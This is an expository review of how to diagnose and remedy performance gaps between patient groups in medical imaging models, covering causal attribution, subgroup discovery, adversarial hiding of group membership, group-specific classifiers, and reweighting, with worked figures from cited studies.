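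The same arithmetic works for the two hospitals. Suppose 60% of hospital B's images are clear, and the model classifies 90% of the clear images and 65% of the unclear ones correctly there, for an overall accuracy of 80%. If the model were as accurate on each kind of image as it is at hospital A, its accuracy at hospital B would be 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%. So 5 points of the gap come from the mix of images, and the other 5 from lower accuracy on similar images. *Who experiences large model decay and why? (2025)* extends this to changes in performance over time or between places, by searching for subgroups that account for a large part of the change. A domain expert must decide in advance the smallest subgroup and the smallest change worth finding.

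When causes interact, the share of the drop in score attributed to each depends on which one the calculation changes first. Suppose a new scanner alone lowers a model's score by 4 points, a new annotator alone lowers it by 6, and both together lower it by 12. The annotator accounts for 6 points if that change comes first and 8 if it comes second. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average over all orders, giving 7 points to the annotator and 5 to the scanner.

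In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) applied this to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. The data covered 53 patients from four centres, with outlines by seven annotators. In one experiment they trained a model on one annotator's outlines and tested it against another's. In the other they trained on three centres and tested on the fourth. They estimated the effect of changing only one factor by training classifiers to tell the old data from the new and using the classifiers' outputs to reweight the cases.

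The table gives each factor's average contribution to the drop in performance, in percent, with its spread. The Dice score measures how much two outlines overlap, and the F1 score accounts for both misses and false alarms.

| Experiment and measure | Annotation | Image acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| New annotator, Dice | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 1.6 ± 7.1 |
| New annotator, F1 | 12.8 ± 14.8 | 5.8 ± 12.3 |
| New centre, Dice | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 6.5 ± 9.1 |
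| New centre, F1 | 8.4 ± 9.8 | 14.2 ± 12.9 |

Gordaliza and colleagues conclude that annotation contributed two to three times more than acquisition in the first experiment, though their figures give a ratio of 4.6 on the Dice score and 2.2 on F1. They conclude that acquisition dominated in the second. On average, the method identified the factor that the researchers had changed. But in seven of the eight cells the spread is larger than the average, so the attribution for any single pair of annotators or centres could easily be wrong.

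The method also needs a correct causal diagram, because it divides a performance gap only among the causes in the diagram and can't identify one that the developer left out.

### Finding a failing group does not explain it

All of these tests start from groups that somebody has already defined, whereas subgroup discovery searches for groups automatically. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* described each chest X-ray with features from the image-and-text model CLIP, added the predictions of the model being tested, and used an algorithm to sort the images into 15 clusters. Across these clusters, the sensitivity of a model that detects an enlarged heart ranged from 0.10 to 0.98, as mentioned earlier. Across groups defined by recorded characteristics such as sex, race or the angle of the X-ray, it ranged only from 0.39 to 0.60.

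Part of that wide range comes from the method. In the cluster with a sensitivity of 0.98, the model also raised false alarms for 98% of the healthy patients. The clustering used the model's predictions, and this cluster mostly contains images that the model calls positive. A group containing every positive prediction and nothing else would have a sensitivity and a false positive rate of 100%, whatever the images showed. The cluster's low AUC of 0.67 follows less directly from the method, but a narrow range of scores tends to lower the AUC too.

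The method does find real groups when researchers know which groups are there. In an earlier study, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, so that both were more common in patients with the disease. The algorithm had no record of the marks, but it found clusters that matched their combinations and captured the differences in accuracy. On real skin images, it found a cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the model was only 5% accurate.

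To look for an explanation of such clusters, the chest X-ray study compared each one with the patients' records. Men with a high body-mass index were over-represented in the cluster with a sensitivity of 0.10, and patients with pacemakers were over-represented in another where the model did badly. Several clusters had no clear description. Two of them had similar profiles in the records, but sensitivity was 0.39 in one and 0.15 in the other. The study states that these associations don't establish why the model fails.

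They guessed that the model relied on pacemakers and tried one remedy, retraining it with group DRO to do better on that cluster. Balanced accuracy on images known to show pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. With only 200 such images, the increase could be chance, so it is weak support for the guess.

*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest evidence that finding a model's failures and explaining them are separate tasks. Its method trains a simple classifier to predict where a model will make mistakes, then finds a caption that fits those cases. One test used a set of faces with a spurious correlation between age and gender, in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely mistakes.

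They also tested it on under-representation, by removing most of the images of one kind of animal or object from each broader category, such as beavers from "aquatic mammals". The top caption named the rare kind in 80% of the categories. The method worked in both cases but produced the same type of output, so a developer could not tell from the caption "a photo of a beaver" whether the model needed more beavers or had learned to rely on the water around them.

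### A checklist

The order below puts the checks that other checks depend on first.

1. Make sure that the gap is real. Count the positive cases in the smaller group, because sensitivity depends only on them. With 50 ill patients, a sensitivity of 80% is uncertain by about 11 points either way. Check whether the gap is in the AUC or only at the chosen threshold.
2. Find out how the data came about. Ask who assigned the labels and from what evidence, at what stage patients had their scans, and who never entered the dataset. Write down the plausible causes and what each one predicts before running any tests.
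3. Have an expert relabel a random sample from every group. If the old labels are worse for one group, fix the test labels before going further. If relabelling is impossible, a confident-learning audit can point to suspect labels.
4. Look for differences that merely accompany the group, such as age, chest drains or the angle of the X-ray. Compare the groups again after balancing the test data for them.
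5. Compare like with like by matching on labels, on risk scores and on a few recorded inputs. Avoid matching on whole images if they reveal the group.
6. Draw a learning curve for the smaller group, adding its examples while holding the other group's number fixed.
7. Train a model on the smaller group alone, and compare it with one trained on equally many cases from the other group.
8. If the gap is still there, try a better measurement on a small number of patients. A large improvement would suggest that the original inputs carried too weak a signal.
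9. Ask clinicians, and people from the affected group, whether the difference should persist. Only then choose the metric and the remedy.

### When the tests disagree

Conflicting results often mean that more than one cause is present. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an automated diagnosis on synthetic patient records, where they knew the cause of every gap. Their method alters the features that stand in for the group and measures how much the predictions change. It then measures how often the labels disagree with the model. From these two measurements it returns one of three verdicts: the model is at fault, the labels are at fault, or there is no material gap.

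The method was right in all 144 cases with one cause or none. When Roy and colleagues introduced both causes in each of 48 runs, it attributed the gap to the model in 21 and to the labels in 27. Each result identified only one of the two causes, so a developer who acted on it would have left the other in place. It is safer to read such results as a ranking of possible causes.

A finding of no material gap can also be wrong. In all 48 runs where the researchers gave the method the wrong stand-in features, it missed the fault in the model. It reported no material gap in 36 runs and identified the labels as the cause in the other 12. Nothing in the output showed that the test had failed. Developers should therefore report which features they tested and the smallest gap they could have detected, and should treat a finding of no material gap as weak evidence when either is doubtful.

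If two tests conflict, the one with more reliable labels and a larger sample deserves more weight. For example, a learning curve that uses the old labels shouldn't outweigh an expert's finding that those labels miss a quarter of the positive cases. If the conflict remains, the most informative next step is usually to try each plausible remedy on a small scale, such as adding a few hundred new patients, new labels or an extra scan, and compare the results on test cases with verified labels. A successful remedy gives the developer something that works, but it doesn't prove the cause, because data from new patients may also have better labels or images.

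Patients need protection while the cause is being investigated. The study that searched for hidden groups in chest X-rays recommends sending patients from a badly served group to a specialist for review, even when nobody can yet explain why the model fails for them.

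## Does it help to hide the group from the model, or to reveal it?

Developers can train a model so that its internal features no longer reveal the group, or they can include the group in the model's input, but neither approach is safe as a default.

### How developers hide the group

A neural network that classifies images has an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers called features or a representation, and a final layer, which turns the features into a prediction. Fair representation learning trains the encoder so that nobody could work out the group from the features. Leaving the group out of the inputs doesn't achieve this, because the image can still reveal it. A chest X-ray, for example, shows the patient's sex.

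A common method is adversarial training. A second classifier, the adversary, tries to predict the group from the features. The adversary keeps improving its guesses, while the encoder keeps changing the features to make those guesses fail without losing what it needs to predict the label. In symbols, the encoder f and the label classifier h minimise

L_label(h(f(x)), y) − λ · L_group(d(f(x)), a)

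where d is the adversary, which tries to make L_group small, and λ sets how much hiding the group counts. If training succeeds, the adversary can do no better than guess.

Predictions depend only on the features, so if the features have the same distribution in every group, the predictions do too. The model then flags the same share of each group, which is called demographic parity. Researchers first developed fair representations to achieve this. Jones and colleagues asked whether the method also helps make predictions accurate for every group.

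### Why hiding can't both matter and cost nothing

The proof uses the earlier notation, in which X_Z is the part of an image that the condition produces, X_A is the part that comes with the group, and data are unbiased if X_A adds nothing once X_Z is known. Hiding the group is "effective" if it removes group information that ordinary training would keep, and "harmless" if, on the test data, the features hold as much information about the label as the whole image does.

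1. X_A carries information about the group, so an encoder that uses X_A gives the group away. Features that hide the group can therefore draw only on X_Z.
2. Ordinary training keeps whatever helps to predict the label and ignores the rest. If the training data are unbiased, X_A doesn't help, so ordinary training already ignores it and there is nothing to remove. Hiding is effective only if the training data are biased.
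3. The information about the label in a test image is I(Y; X_Z, X_A) = I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A | X_Z), where I measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Features built from X_Z alone can hold at most the first term. Hiding is harmless only if the second term is zero, which means that the test data are unbiased.
4. Data from a single distribution can't be both biased and unbiased. When the training and test data share a distribution, hiding the group can't be both effective and harmless.

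Most evaluations split one dataset at random into training and test data, so the proof applies to them. This explains why several large comparisons found no consistent gain over ordinary training.

Step 2 is an idealisation. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) made patients' sex much harder to predict from the features of chest X-ray models. The AUC for sex fell from 0.98 to about 0.6, while the AUC for disease fell by only 0.01. The ordinary models had evidently kept far more information about sex than predicting disease required. Jones and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail when a model fits poorly or has too little data, and that hiding the group might then help the model learn from fewer examples.

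The proof also doesn't establish how large the loss is. It allows that hiding the group might work, but only when the training data are biased and the test data are not. Features that hide the group must come from X_Z, but they need not preserve all of it.

### The experiment with 660 training runs

To see what happens in that remaining case, Jones and colleagues used the five medical datasets and eleven combinations of dataset and group from their earlier work on mislabelled images. They treated the original data as unbiased and made three biased versions. Each altered half of the positive cases in one group:

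- For a prevalence difference, they deleted the cases.
- For a manifestation difference, they made the images less sharp.
- For an annotation difference, they relabelled the cases as negative.

They trained ordinary models, adversarial models, and models that hide the group only among cases with the same label. Eleven combinations, four versions of the data, three methods and five repetitions gave 660 runs. They tested every model on unaltered data.

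When the training data were also unaltered, hiding the group left accuracy about the same or lowered it, as expected from the proof. When the training data were biased, hiding the group raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group only if the bias was a manifestation difference and the images showed the group clearly. It helped little when cases had been deleted or mislabelled. When the images showed the group only faintly, hiding the group substantially lowered accuracy for both groups, whatever the bias. Models that hid the group only within each label followed the same pattern.

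A model that can barely detect the group can't use it much, so hiding the group can't help much either. Jones and colleagues suggest that the faint traces of the group may also be entangled with signs of disease, so that removing the traces removes those signs too. But their training settings may have added to the harm. They used the same settings for all eleven combinations, and made the penalty so strong that the adversary did about as well as always guessing the more common group. A weaker penalty might have done less harm on the skin and retina images. The combinations in which the group was easiest to detect were again all chest X-rays.

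The success with altered images is decent evidence that hiding the group can stop a model from relying on a removable mark that happens to accompany the disease, but weaker evidence about diseases that really look different across groups. Only ill patients in one group had blurred images, so an ordinary model could learn that blur means illness and that a sharp image from that group probably means health. This rule fails on sharp test images. Because blur also reveals the group, training an encoder to hide the group encourages it to ignore the blur. The blur therefore acted much like a chest drain. Late referral is different because the disease itself has advanced.

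### How this changes the earlier advice

The checklist in *No Fair Lunch* suggested hiding the group from the model when groups differ unfairly in prevalence, but not when they differ unfairly in appearance. Jones and colleagues gave this advice partly because adversarial training had done well on benchmarks with unequal prevalence. The later experiment found the opposite pattern. Hiding the group helped when images had been altered, but gave almost no benefit when cases had been deleted.

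Parikh and colleagues supply a reason. If a share π₀ of one group and π₁ of another is positive, and a classifier flags the same share of both groups, its error rates must satisfy

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

Suppose 20% of one group and 40% of the other are ill. A perfect classifier would flag 20% and 40%. A classifier that flags 30% of each group must raise at least 10 false alarms per 100 people in the first group and miss at least 10 ill people per 100 people in the second.

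This bound applies to data with unequal prevalence. Hiding the group can also hurt performance on an unbiased test set, contrary to what was hoped, because the encoder learns from the biased data. In the earlier example of the shadow on a scan, the shadow appears in 24% of one group and in 38% of a group where the disease is twice as common. A feature that records the shadow therefore carries some information about the group. An encoder that hides the group completely has to discard part of the best sign of disease, and that part is still missing when the test data has equal prevalence.

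Making a model's predictions independent of the group can even require the model to use the group. If two groups have different rates of disease, the model must be stricter with one of them to flag equal shares of both, so it has to tell them apart. Parikh and colleagues warn that similar patients from different groups may then receive different treatment.

Hiding the group only among cases with the same label avoids part of this problem. The features may then differ between groups overall, as long as ill patients in one group look like ill patients in the other, and likewise for healthy patients. If this fully succeeded, both groups would have the same true and false positive rates. Parikh and colleagues compared the two versions after removing half of the positive cases from one group in both the training and test data. Each cell gives the AUC for the task, then the gap between groups in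 error rates (the equalised-odds gap).

| Task | Ordinary training | Group hidden overall | Group hidden within each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 0.89; 0.28 | 0.79; 0.40 | 0.86; 0.08 |
| Dutch | 0.90; 0.05 | 0.71; 0.31 | 0.89; 0.03 |
| Communities & Crime | 0.85; 0.20 | 0.67; 0.28 | 0.85; 0.28 |
| Credit (Taiwan) | 0.75; 0.08 | 0.68; 0.14 | 0.75; 0.01 |
| Reoffending (Compas) | 0.71; 0.15 | 0.64; 0.11 | 0.69; 0.04 |
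| Fluid in the lungs, X-ray | 0.84; 0.10 | 0.83; 0.05 | 0.83; 0.02 |
| Enlarged heart, X-ray | 0.85; 0.09 | 0.84; 0.05 | 0.84; 0.01 |

Hiding the group clearly made the models of tabular data worse overall, and it widened the gap in four of those five rows. On the X-rays it barely hurt performance and halved the gap, which fits the theory less well. One likely reason is that the method hid the group less completely there. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier successes also came from incomplete removal, which removes excess information but keeps the useful part. However, for fluid in the lungs, hiding the group doubled the difference between men and women in how often a positive prediction was right, from 0.08 to 0.16.

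Hiding the group within each label did better in nearly every row. The exception, Communities & Crime, had fewer than 80 test records for one group. This method also held up better when the researchers changed the prevalence after training, which matters for a model that moves between hospitals. But if ill patients in one group are at a later stage of disease, the encoder must give their severe cases the same features as mild cases in the other group, and a doctor can no longer read severity from the output.

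So the 2023 advice needs partial revision. Hiding the group overall is a poor first choice when prevalence differs between groups. Hiding it within each label looks better in theory but brought no clear gain in accuracy in the 660 runs. Resampling, which *No Fair Lunch* also recommended, is simpler and doesn't force the encoder to discard signs of disease. When a disease looks different across groups, better data are still needed, despite a success with artificial blur.

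### The failure on grey photographs

Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) introduced CIFAR-S, the benchmark of partly grey photographs mentioned earlier, in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*. It has 50,000 small training images in ten categories. In five categories, 95% of the training images are in colour and 5% are grey, and in the other five the proportions are reversed. The test images are half colour and half grey in every category.

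Ordinary training reached 88.5% accuracy. On colour images alone it reached 89.0%, while a model trained without any colour images reached 93.0%, so the misleading link with colour did more harm than leaving colour out of training. Two versions of adversarial training lowered accuracy to 83.8% and 84.1%. They also didn't hide colour very well, since a simple classifier could use the features to tell colour from grey 99.0% of the time before adversarial training and 78.2% afterwards.

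Wang and colleagues blame redundant encoding, meaning that useful features also reveal the group. A bank that wants to ignore an applicant's gender still needs to know their job, and "nurse" suggests a woman. To test this, they trained a model only on colour photographs, so it could not learn to use the presence of colour as a shortcut. Its features still separated colour from grey images with 82% accuracy. Learning to recognise objects seems to produce features that respond to colour, so suppressing those features can also harm recognition.

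The conjecture in *No Fair Lunch* that greying an image changes how the object itself looks is compatible with this. It fits less well with the later experiment, where hiding the group helped only when the images had been altered. The bound from Parikh and colleagues suggests another explanation. In the training data, 95% of colour photographs but only 5% of grey ones belong to the five mostly-colour categories. If a model hid colour completely, its error rates on colour and grey training images would have to add up to at least 90 percentage points. CIFAR-S combines a change in appearance with an extreme difference in prevalence, and the difference in prevalence may be why adversarial training fails on it.

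### When revealing the group makes sense

Revealing the group makes sense when the label will keep appearing differently across groups, as breast cancer does in men and women. In the earlier bell-curve example, using each group's own cut-off raised the model's accuracy from 81% to 84%. The gain depends on how much the input already shows about the group. Giving a model the patient's sex adds little to a chest X-ray, where sex is easy to see, but could add more to a photograph of the retina.

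Lasting differences in prevalence between groups can also justify revealing the group to the model. For example, *No Fair Lunch* suggests supplying a patient's age if the model can't judge it reliably from the image.

Revealing the group is harmful when one group's labels are biased. As Jones and Glocker explain, a model that can identify the group can learn a separate rule for it from the biased labels. Hiding the group spreads the error over both groups instead of removing it. The subgroup-conditioned decoder described earlier avoids this problem by always predicting in the style of a group whose labels are trusted.

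### Separate classifiers and separate outputs

The fullest way to reveal the group is to train a separate classifier for each one. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme case where this is necessary. A measurement above zero means "positive" in the majority group and "negative" in the minority. Two separate linear classifiers make no mistakes, but a single one can't do better than chance for both groups at once, because it gives the measurement the same weight in both. Adding the group as another input doesn't help, because it only shifts the cut-off and can't change which side of it is labelled positive.

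Small groups pay for this freedom, because their classifier no longer learns from anyone else. Dwork and colleagues therefore let each classifier borrow. When training the one for group k, they minimise

n_k × (error in group k) + θ × n_other × (error in other groups)

where the n's count examples and θ lies between 0 and 1. A value of 0 gives fully separate training and 1 pools everyone. With 400 examples from the group, 10,000 from others and θ at 0.1, the outsiders count for as much as 1,000 examples. The developer picks the θ that works best on held-out data.

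They tested borrowing with linear regression on several dozen public datasets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no column as a stand-in for the group. Borrowing reduced error on many of the datasets. Without it, separate models did significantly worse on a number of datasets than one shared model with the group as an input.

*To Split or Not to Split* (2020) defines the benefit of splitting as the improvement for the worst-served group when the best possible separate classifiers for each group replace the best possible shared one. This benefit can't be negative, because the separate classifiers could always copy the shared one. If splitting does make results worse in practice, the cause must be limited data or imperfect training.

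A compromise is to share the encoder and give each group its own output layer, or head. Wang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-S, with one head for colour images and one for grey. They also did it on celebrity photographs, with one head for men and one for women, to recognise attributes such as smiling. The figures are accuracy for CIFAR-S and average precision for the photographs, weighted so that men and women count equally.

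| Method | CIFAR-S | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5 | 74.7 |
| Oversampling rare combinations | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| Adversarial training (best version tested) | 84.1 | 71.9 |
| Two heads, using only the image's own group's head | 88.9 | 73.8 |
| Two heads, adding up both heads' scores | 92.0 | 76.3 |

Using only the head for the image's own group was hardly better than ordinary training on CIFAR-S, and slightly worse on faces. The colour head was trained on only 250 colour images of each mostly-grey category, so it was weak on those categories, where the grey head was strong. Adding the two heads' scores combined their strengths. The best version used the group during training and ignored it during prediction, which suits a spurious correlation. If the groups have a lasting difference in appearance, averaging the heads would blur a distinction that the model ought to keep.

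On faces, the two heads helped most for attributes found mainly in one sex. For attributes spread more evenly between the sexes, the harm from training each head on fewer examples outweighed the benefit. Oversampling did better than any version with two heads.

*Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (2021) found that the two-headed model's accuracy on colour images was only 59.25% with a smaller version of CIFAR-S, compared with 92.4% in the original study. Some of that fall would happen to any model trained on so little data. Still, the two-headed model's advantage measured on 50,000 images may not carry over to a hospital with a few hundred patients from a group.

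### When the group is just another input

The easiest way to reveal the group is to add it to the model's inputs, as many clinical risk scores do. If training finds the best fit, this can't raise the average error on the training data, because the model could always ignore the new input. But the error for one group can rise even when the average falls.

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, give an example from sleep apnoea screening with 1,152 patients. Adding age group and sex to a logistic regression cut the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. The same thing happened on test data.

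An invented example from the same paper explains how. Suppose that all 25 young men and all 25 old women have a condition, while none of the 24 young women or 27 old men do. Without age and sex, the best model calls everyone healthy and makes 50 errors. With them, a linear model can add something for being young and something for being female, but it cannot treat the combination differently from the sum of the two. Its best option is to call everyone ill except the old men. Total errors fall to 24, but all of them are now on young women, a group on which the model without age and sex made no errors.

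Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for using a group attribute. The model should do at least as well for every group as a model without the attribute, and no group should get better results by claiming to belong to another. They tested the standard approach, logistic regression with a separate input for each attribute, on six clinical datasets. In four of them, it violated a condition for at least one group by a statistically significant difference in error rate. The exact count is somewhat uncertain because the paper states its significance test with the inequality reversed.

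No single technique avoided making some groups worse off. Training a separate model for each group lowered the test error for sleep apnoea from 34.2% to 26.2%, but the worst-affected group did 7.8 points worse than it did with a model that had no group information. In another dataset, separate models raised error by about 10% for HIV-positive patients over 30.

A newer framework, in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025), evaluates such models by the smallest gain of any group. A positive value means that every group benefits. On the sleep apnoea training data, the smallest gain is −2.8 points, although the average gain is 1.0.

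Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend giving each group whichever model serves it best: one without group attributes, one with them, or a separate model for that group. They tested this by predicting death among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury. Adding sex and race reduced overall error by 1.4 points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men. For Black women, a separate model cut error by 33 points from 55.5%. These figures are very uncertain because only a fifth of the patients were held out for testing, and they were divided among six groups. Choosing the best of three models on the same few patients also overstates its performance, so developers need to confirm the choice on new patients.

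Dwork and colleagues note that some jurisdictions forbid different rules for different demographic groups in tasks such as hiring, so the law may not let a model use the group. Suriyakumar and colleagues argue for recording race even where a model may not or should not use it, because otherwise nobody can find out which groups the model does worse for. They also argue for telling patients that race is recorded to check the model's performance.

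## What happens when the remedy does not match the cause?

The best-documented case of a remedy aimed at the wrong cause involves chest X-ray models that diagnose one sex better than the other. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers attributed the gap first to the number of examples, then to anatomy, and finally to objects in the images.

### Three explanations for one gap

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of the number of examples. They trained models on sets that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% female, drawn from two public collections, NIH ChestX-ray14 (112,120 images) and CheXpert (224,316). Men and women had the same number of cases of each disease, and the researchers repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data.

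Models trained on one sex had a lower AUC on the other. Even when a sex supplied a quarter of the images, its average AUC was significantly lower than with balanced data. Models trained on balanced data did about as well on each sex as models trained only on that sex. Balancing the data is therefore a good remedy for the part of the gap caused by imbalance, but for some diseases a gap remained.

Researchers suspected that the rest of the gap came from breast tissue, which also makes women's X-rays harder for human radiologists to read, according to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*. Nina Weng and colleagues tested this in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*. They trained classifiers on sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% female, using one image per patient because some patients had more than a hundred.

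When detecting collapsed lungs, the models did better on men in the NIH data, regardless of the share of women in the training set, but better on women in CheXpert. A difference in anatomy should favour the same sex in both collections. Cropping out the lower two fifths of every image, which removes the breasts, slightly lowered performance for both sexes and left the gap. Weng and colleagues also trained models on each collection and tested them on the other. A large gap appeared only on NIH test images, regardless of where the training images came from, so something about the test data must have contributed.

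Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found a likely cause by sorting images into clusters and comparing the clusters where the model did best and worst. The model gave higher scores to images with a chest drain, whether or not the patient had a collapsed lung. Drains are the standard treatment for a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on them mostly recognises patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

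In the NIH data, 49.5% of men with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 42.8% of women, which makes the men's cases easier for a model that relies on drains. In CheXpert, about half of the patients of each sex with a collapsed lung had a drain, but so did 23.0% of the men and 14.7% of the women without the condition, so the model should give more false alarms for men. A model that detected only drains would have an AUC of 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women in CheXpert. These differences would explain why the gap changes direction between the collections.

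On CheXpert test data with the natural mix of drains, the AUC differed significantly between men and women (p < 0.001). When Olesen and colleagues balanced the test data so that both sexes had the same share of drains, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1).

They could do this only for drains and only in CheXpert, since nobody had labelled drains in the NIH patients without a collapsed lung. The NIH gap may also have another cause, because even a model that flagged every drain and nothing else would detect only 6.7 percentage points more of the men's cases than of the women's.

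The evidence about ECG wires is weaker. For atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses air, wires appeared in 95% of the hand-checked images from the cluster of healthy patients where the model did worst, and in 10% from the cluster where it did best. Among patients with the condition, wires appeared in 50% of the checked images from the worst cluster and 99% from the best. This suggests that the model uses wires as a sign of disease, but the researchers didn't test whether balancing them closes the gap between the sexes.

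### Correcting for the group that looks worst off

Alloula and colleagues tested this case in experiments where they knew the cause. In their X-ray version, the model detects fluid around the lungs, the misleading cue is a pacemaker, and the visible group is the patient's sex. The cue agrees with the label in 95% of training images for one sex and 80% for the other. In the test data it agrees half the time, so it does not help predict the label. They set up the same structure in datasets of handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and online comments.

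They compared ordinary training with four remedies. Two of them reweight groups. With k groups, where L_g is the average loss in group g, these methods choose the model that minimises

resampling: (1/k) Σ_g L_g

group DRO: max_g L_g

The third remedy gives each group its own output head, and the fourth hides group membership among cases with the same label. The researchers trained 306 models in all, varying the groups to which they applied each method.

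The ordinary X-ray model's accuracy differed by 11.6 percentage points between the sexes and by 5.8 between patients with and without a pacemaker when it was tested on data with the same bias as the training data. On the unbiased test data, the difference was 5.2 points for sex and 22.0 for pacemakers. A developer with only the biased data would naturally choose sex as the target of the remedy.

Choosing the visible group lowered the AUC in 10 of the 16 combinations of dataset and method, by as much as 0.14. The paper reports no effect in four others and doesn't account for the remaining two. The table averages the results of the two reweighting methods and gives accuracy for the visible groups, such as men and women.

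| Groups used for reweighting | Accuracy, worse-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Visible group | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| Random groups | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| Label and cue | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| Label, cue and visible group | 0.792 | 0.020 |
| Label and cue, with half the group annotations corrupted | 0.741 | 0.056 |

Reweighting by the visible group did no better than reweighting by groups drawn at random. The drop from 0.705 to 0.694 is smaller than the variation between runs, so for these two methods a mismatched remedy is closer to useless than to harmful. The gain from targeting the cause is several times larger than that variation, and much of it remains when the annotations are bad.

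### Why the choice of groups matters so much

Reweighting changes how common each group is in training, so it can only undo a distortion that shows up in the sizes of the chosen groups. Label, cue and visible group form eight combinations, and each makes up 12.5% of the test data. In the table below, each of the first four rows covers two combinations, one per label, and gives the share of the data that each combination makes up.

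| | Training data | Balanced by visible group | Balanced by label and cue | Balanced by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, cue right | 23.75% | 23.75% | 13.6% | 12.5% |
| First group, cue wrong | 1.25% | 1.25% | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| Second group, cue right | 20% | 20% | 11.4% | 12.5% |
| Second group, cue wrong | 5% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Divergence from the test data | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.113 | 0 |

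The last row is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With p_i for the share of combination i, it is

D = Σ_i (1/8) ln[(1/8) / p_i]

(The paper writes the divergence with the two distributions the other way round, but its figures match this formula.)

Balancing by sex does nothing here because each sex already supplies half the images. Balancing the four combinations of label and cue restores most of the cases in which the cue is wrong, but four fifths of those cases still come from the second group. Balancing by label, cue and visible group together also corrects this, which explains why it gave the best results even though sex had nothing to do with the original fault.

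Across the four datasets, the divergence that reweighting could reach correlated strongly with performance on the test data (0.73 to 0.97). Most groupings have a divergence close to 0.527 or 0.113, so the correlation mainly reflects the difference between groupings that capture the cue and groupings that don't. To calculate the divergence, a developer also needs to know what unbiased data would look like, and usually doesn't.

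Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only spurious correlations, not under-representation or differences in how the label appears or is annotated. Their result may not hold for those causes, since reweighting can't add examples that the data lack.

### Which causes robust training helps with

Yang and colleagues covered more causes. They compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, training over 10,000 models, and grouped the datasets by their main problem. They also rebalanced the data separately for the layers that learn features and for the last layer, which turns features into a prediction. The table shows the change in the worst group's accuracy relative to ordinary training.

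| Main problem in the data | Rebalancing for the features | Rebalancing for the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| One label is rare | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Under-representation | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Groups missing from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

When the cause is a spurious correlation, the network has usually learned the useful features already, but its last layer puts too much weight on the spurious ones. Retraining that layer on balanced data fixes the problem. If a group is rare, the network's features for it are inadequate, so retraining the last layer does not help.

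The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. Half of the datasets have more than one of these problems. The methods also had no group labels in the main experiments, so they balanced the classes instead of the groups, which works much better for a rare label than for a rare group.

In medical imaging, the average benefit is hard to detect. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared 11 methods on ten datasets, training over 7,000 models. No method significantly beat ordinary training on the worst group's AUC, the gap between groups or the overall AUC, whether the test data resembled the training data or came from elsewhere.

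Zong and colleagues suggest that a method may succeed against the problem it was designed for and fail against other problems or a mixture of them. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because they ranked the methods across datasets with different problems. A method that worked very well against one problem could still have an unremarkable average rank.

A newer comparison, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), had similar results. Well-tuned ordinary training matched or beat many specialised methods, and none of those methods performed best on every dataset. RandAug, which randomly alters training images and wasn't designed for fairness, improved both accuracy and fairness on several datasets.

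### Levelling down

A method can also narrow the gap between groups by lowering accuracy for both. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested existing fairness methods on the celebrity photographs, averaging over 13 attributes such as eyeglasses. All of the methods lowered accuracy for both groups, and the gap narrowed because the better-served group lost more.

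Their explanation starts from the fact that a large image model fits its training data almost perfectly. It makes hardly any training errors in either group, so a penalty for unequal training errors has nothing to correct. The gap on new images comes almost entirely from variance:

gap ≈ |V_0 − V_1|

The penalty can still disturb training, and a worse model often looks fairer. For example, a model that guesses at random has the same true positive rate in every group.

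Zietlow and colleagues reduced the variance instead, by generating synthetic faces that blend similar real ones. With 10,000 training images, this raised the worse-served group's accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in true positive rates grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points. A developer who judged by the gap would have rejected the only approach in the study that helped that group. The researchers recommend judging a model by its error on the worst-served group and collecting more data there.

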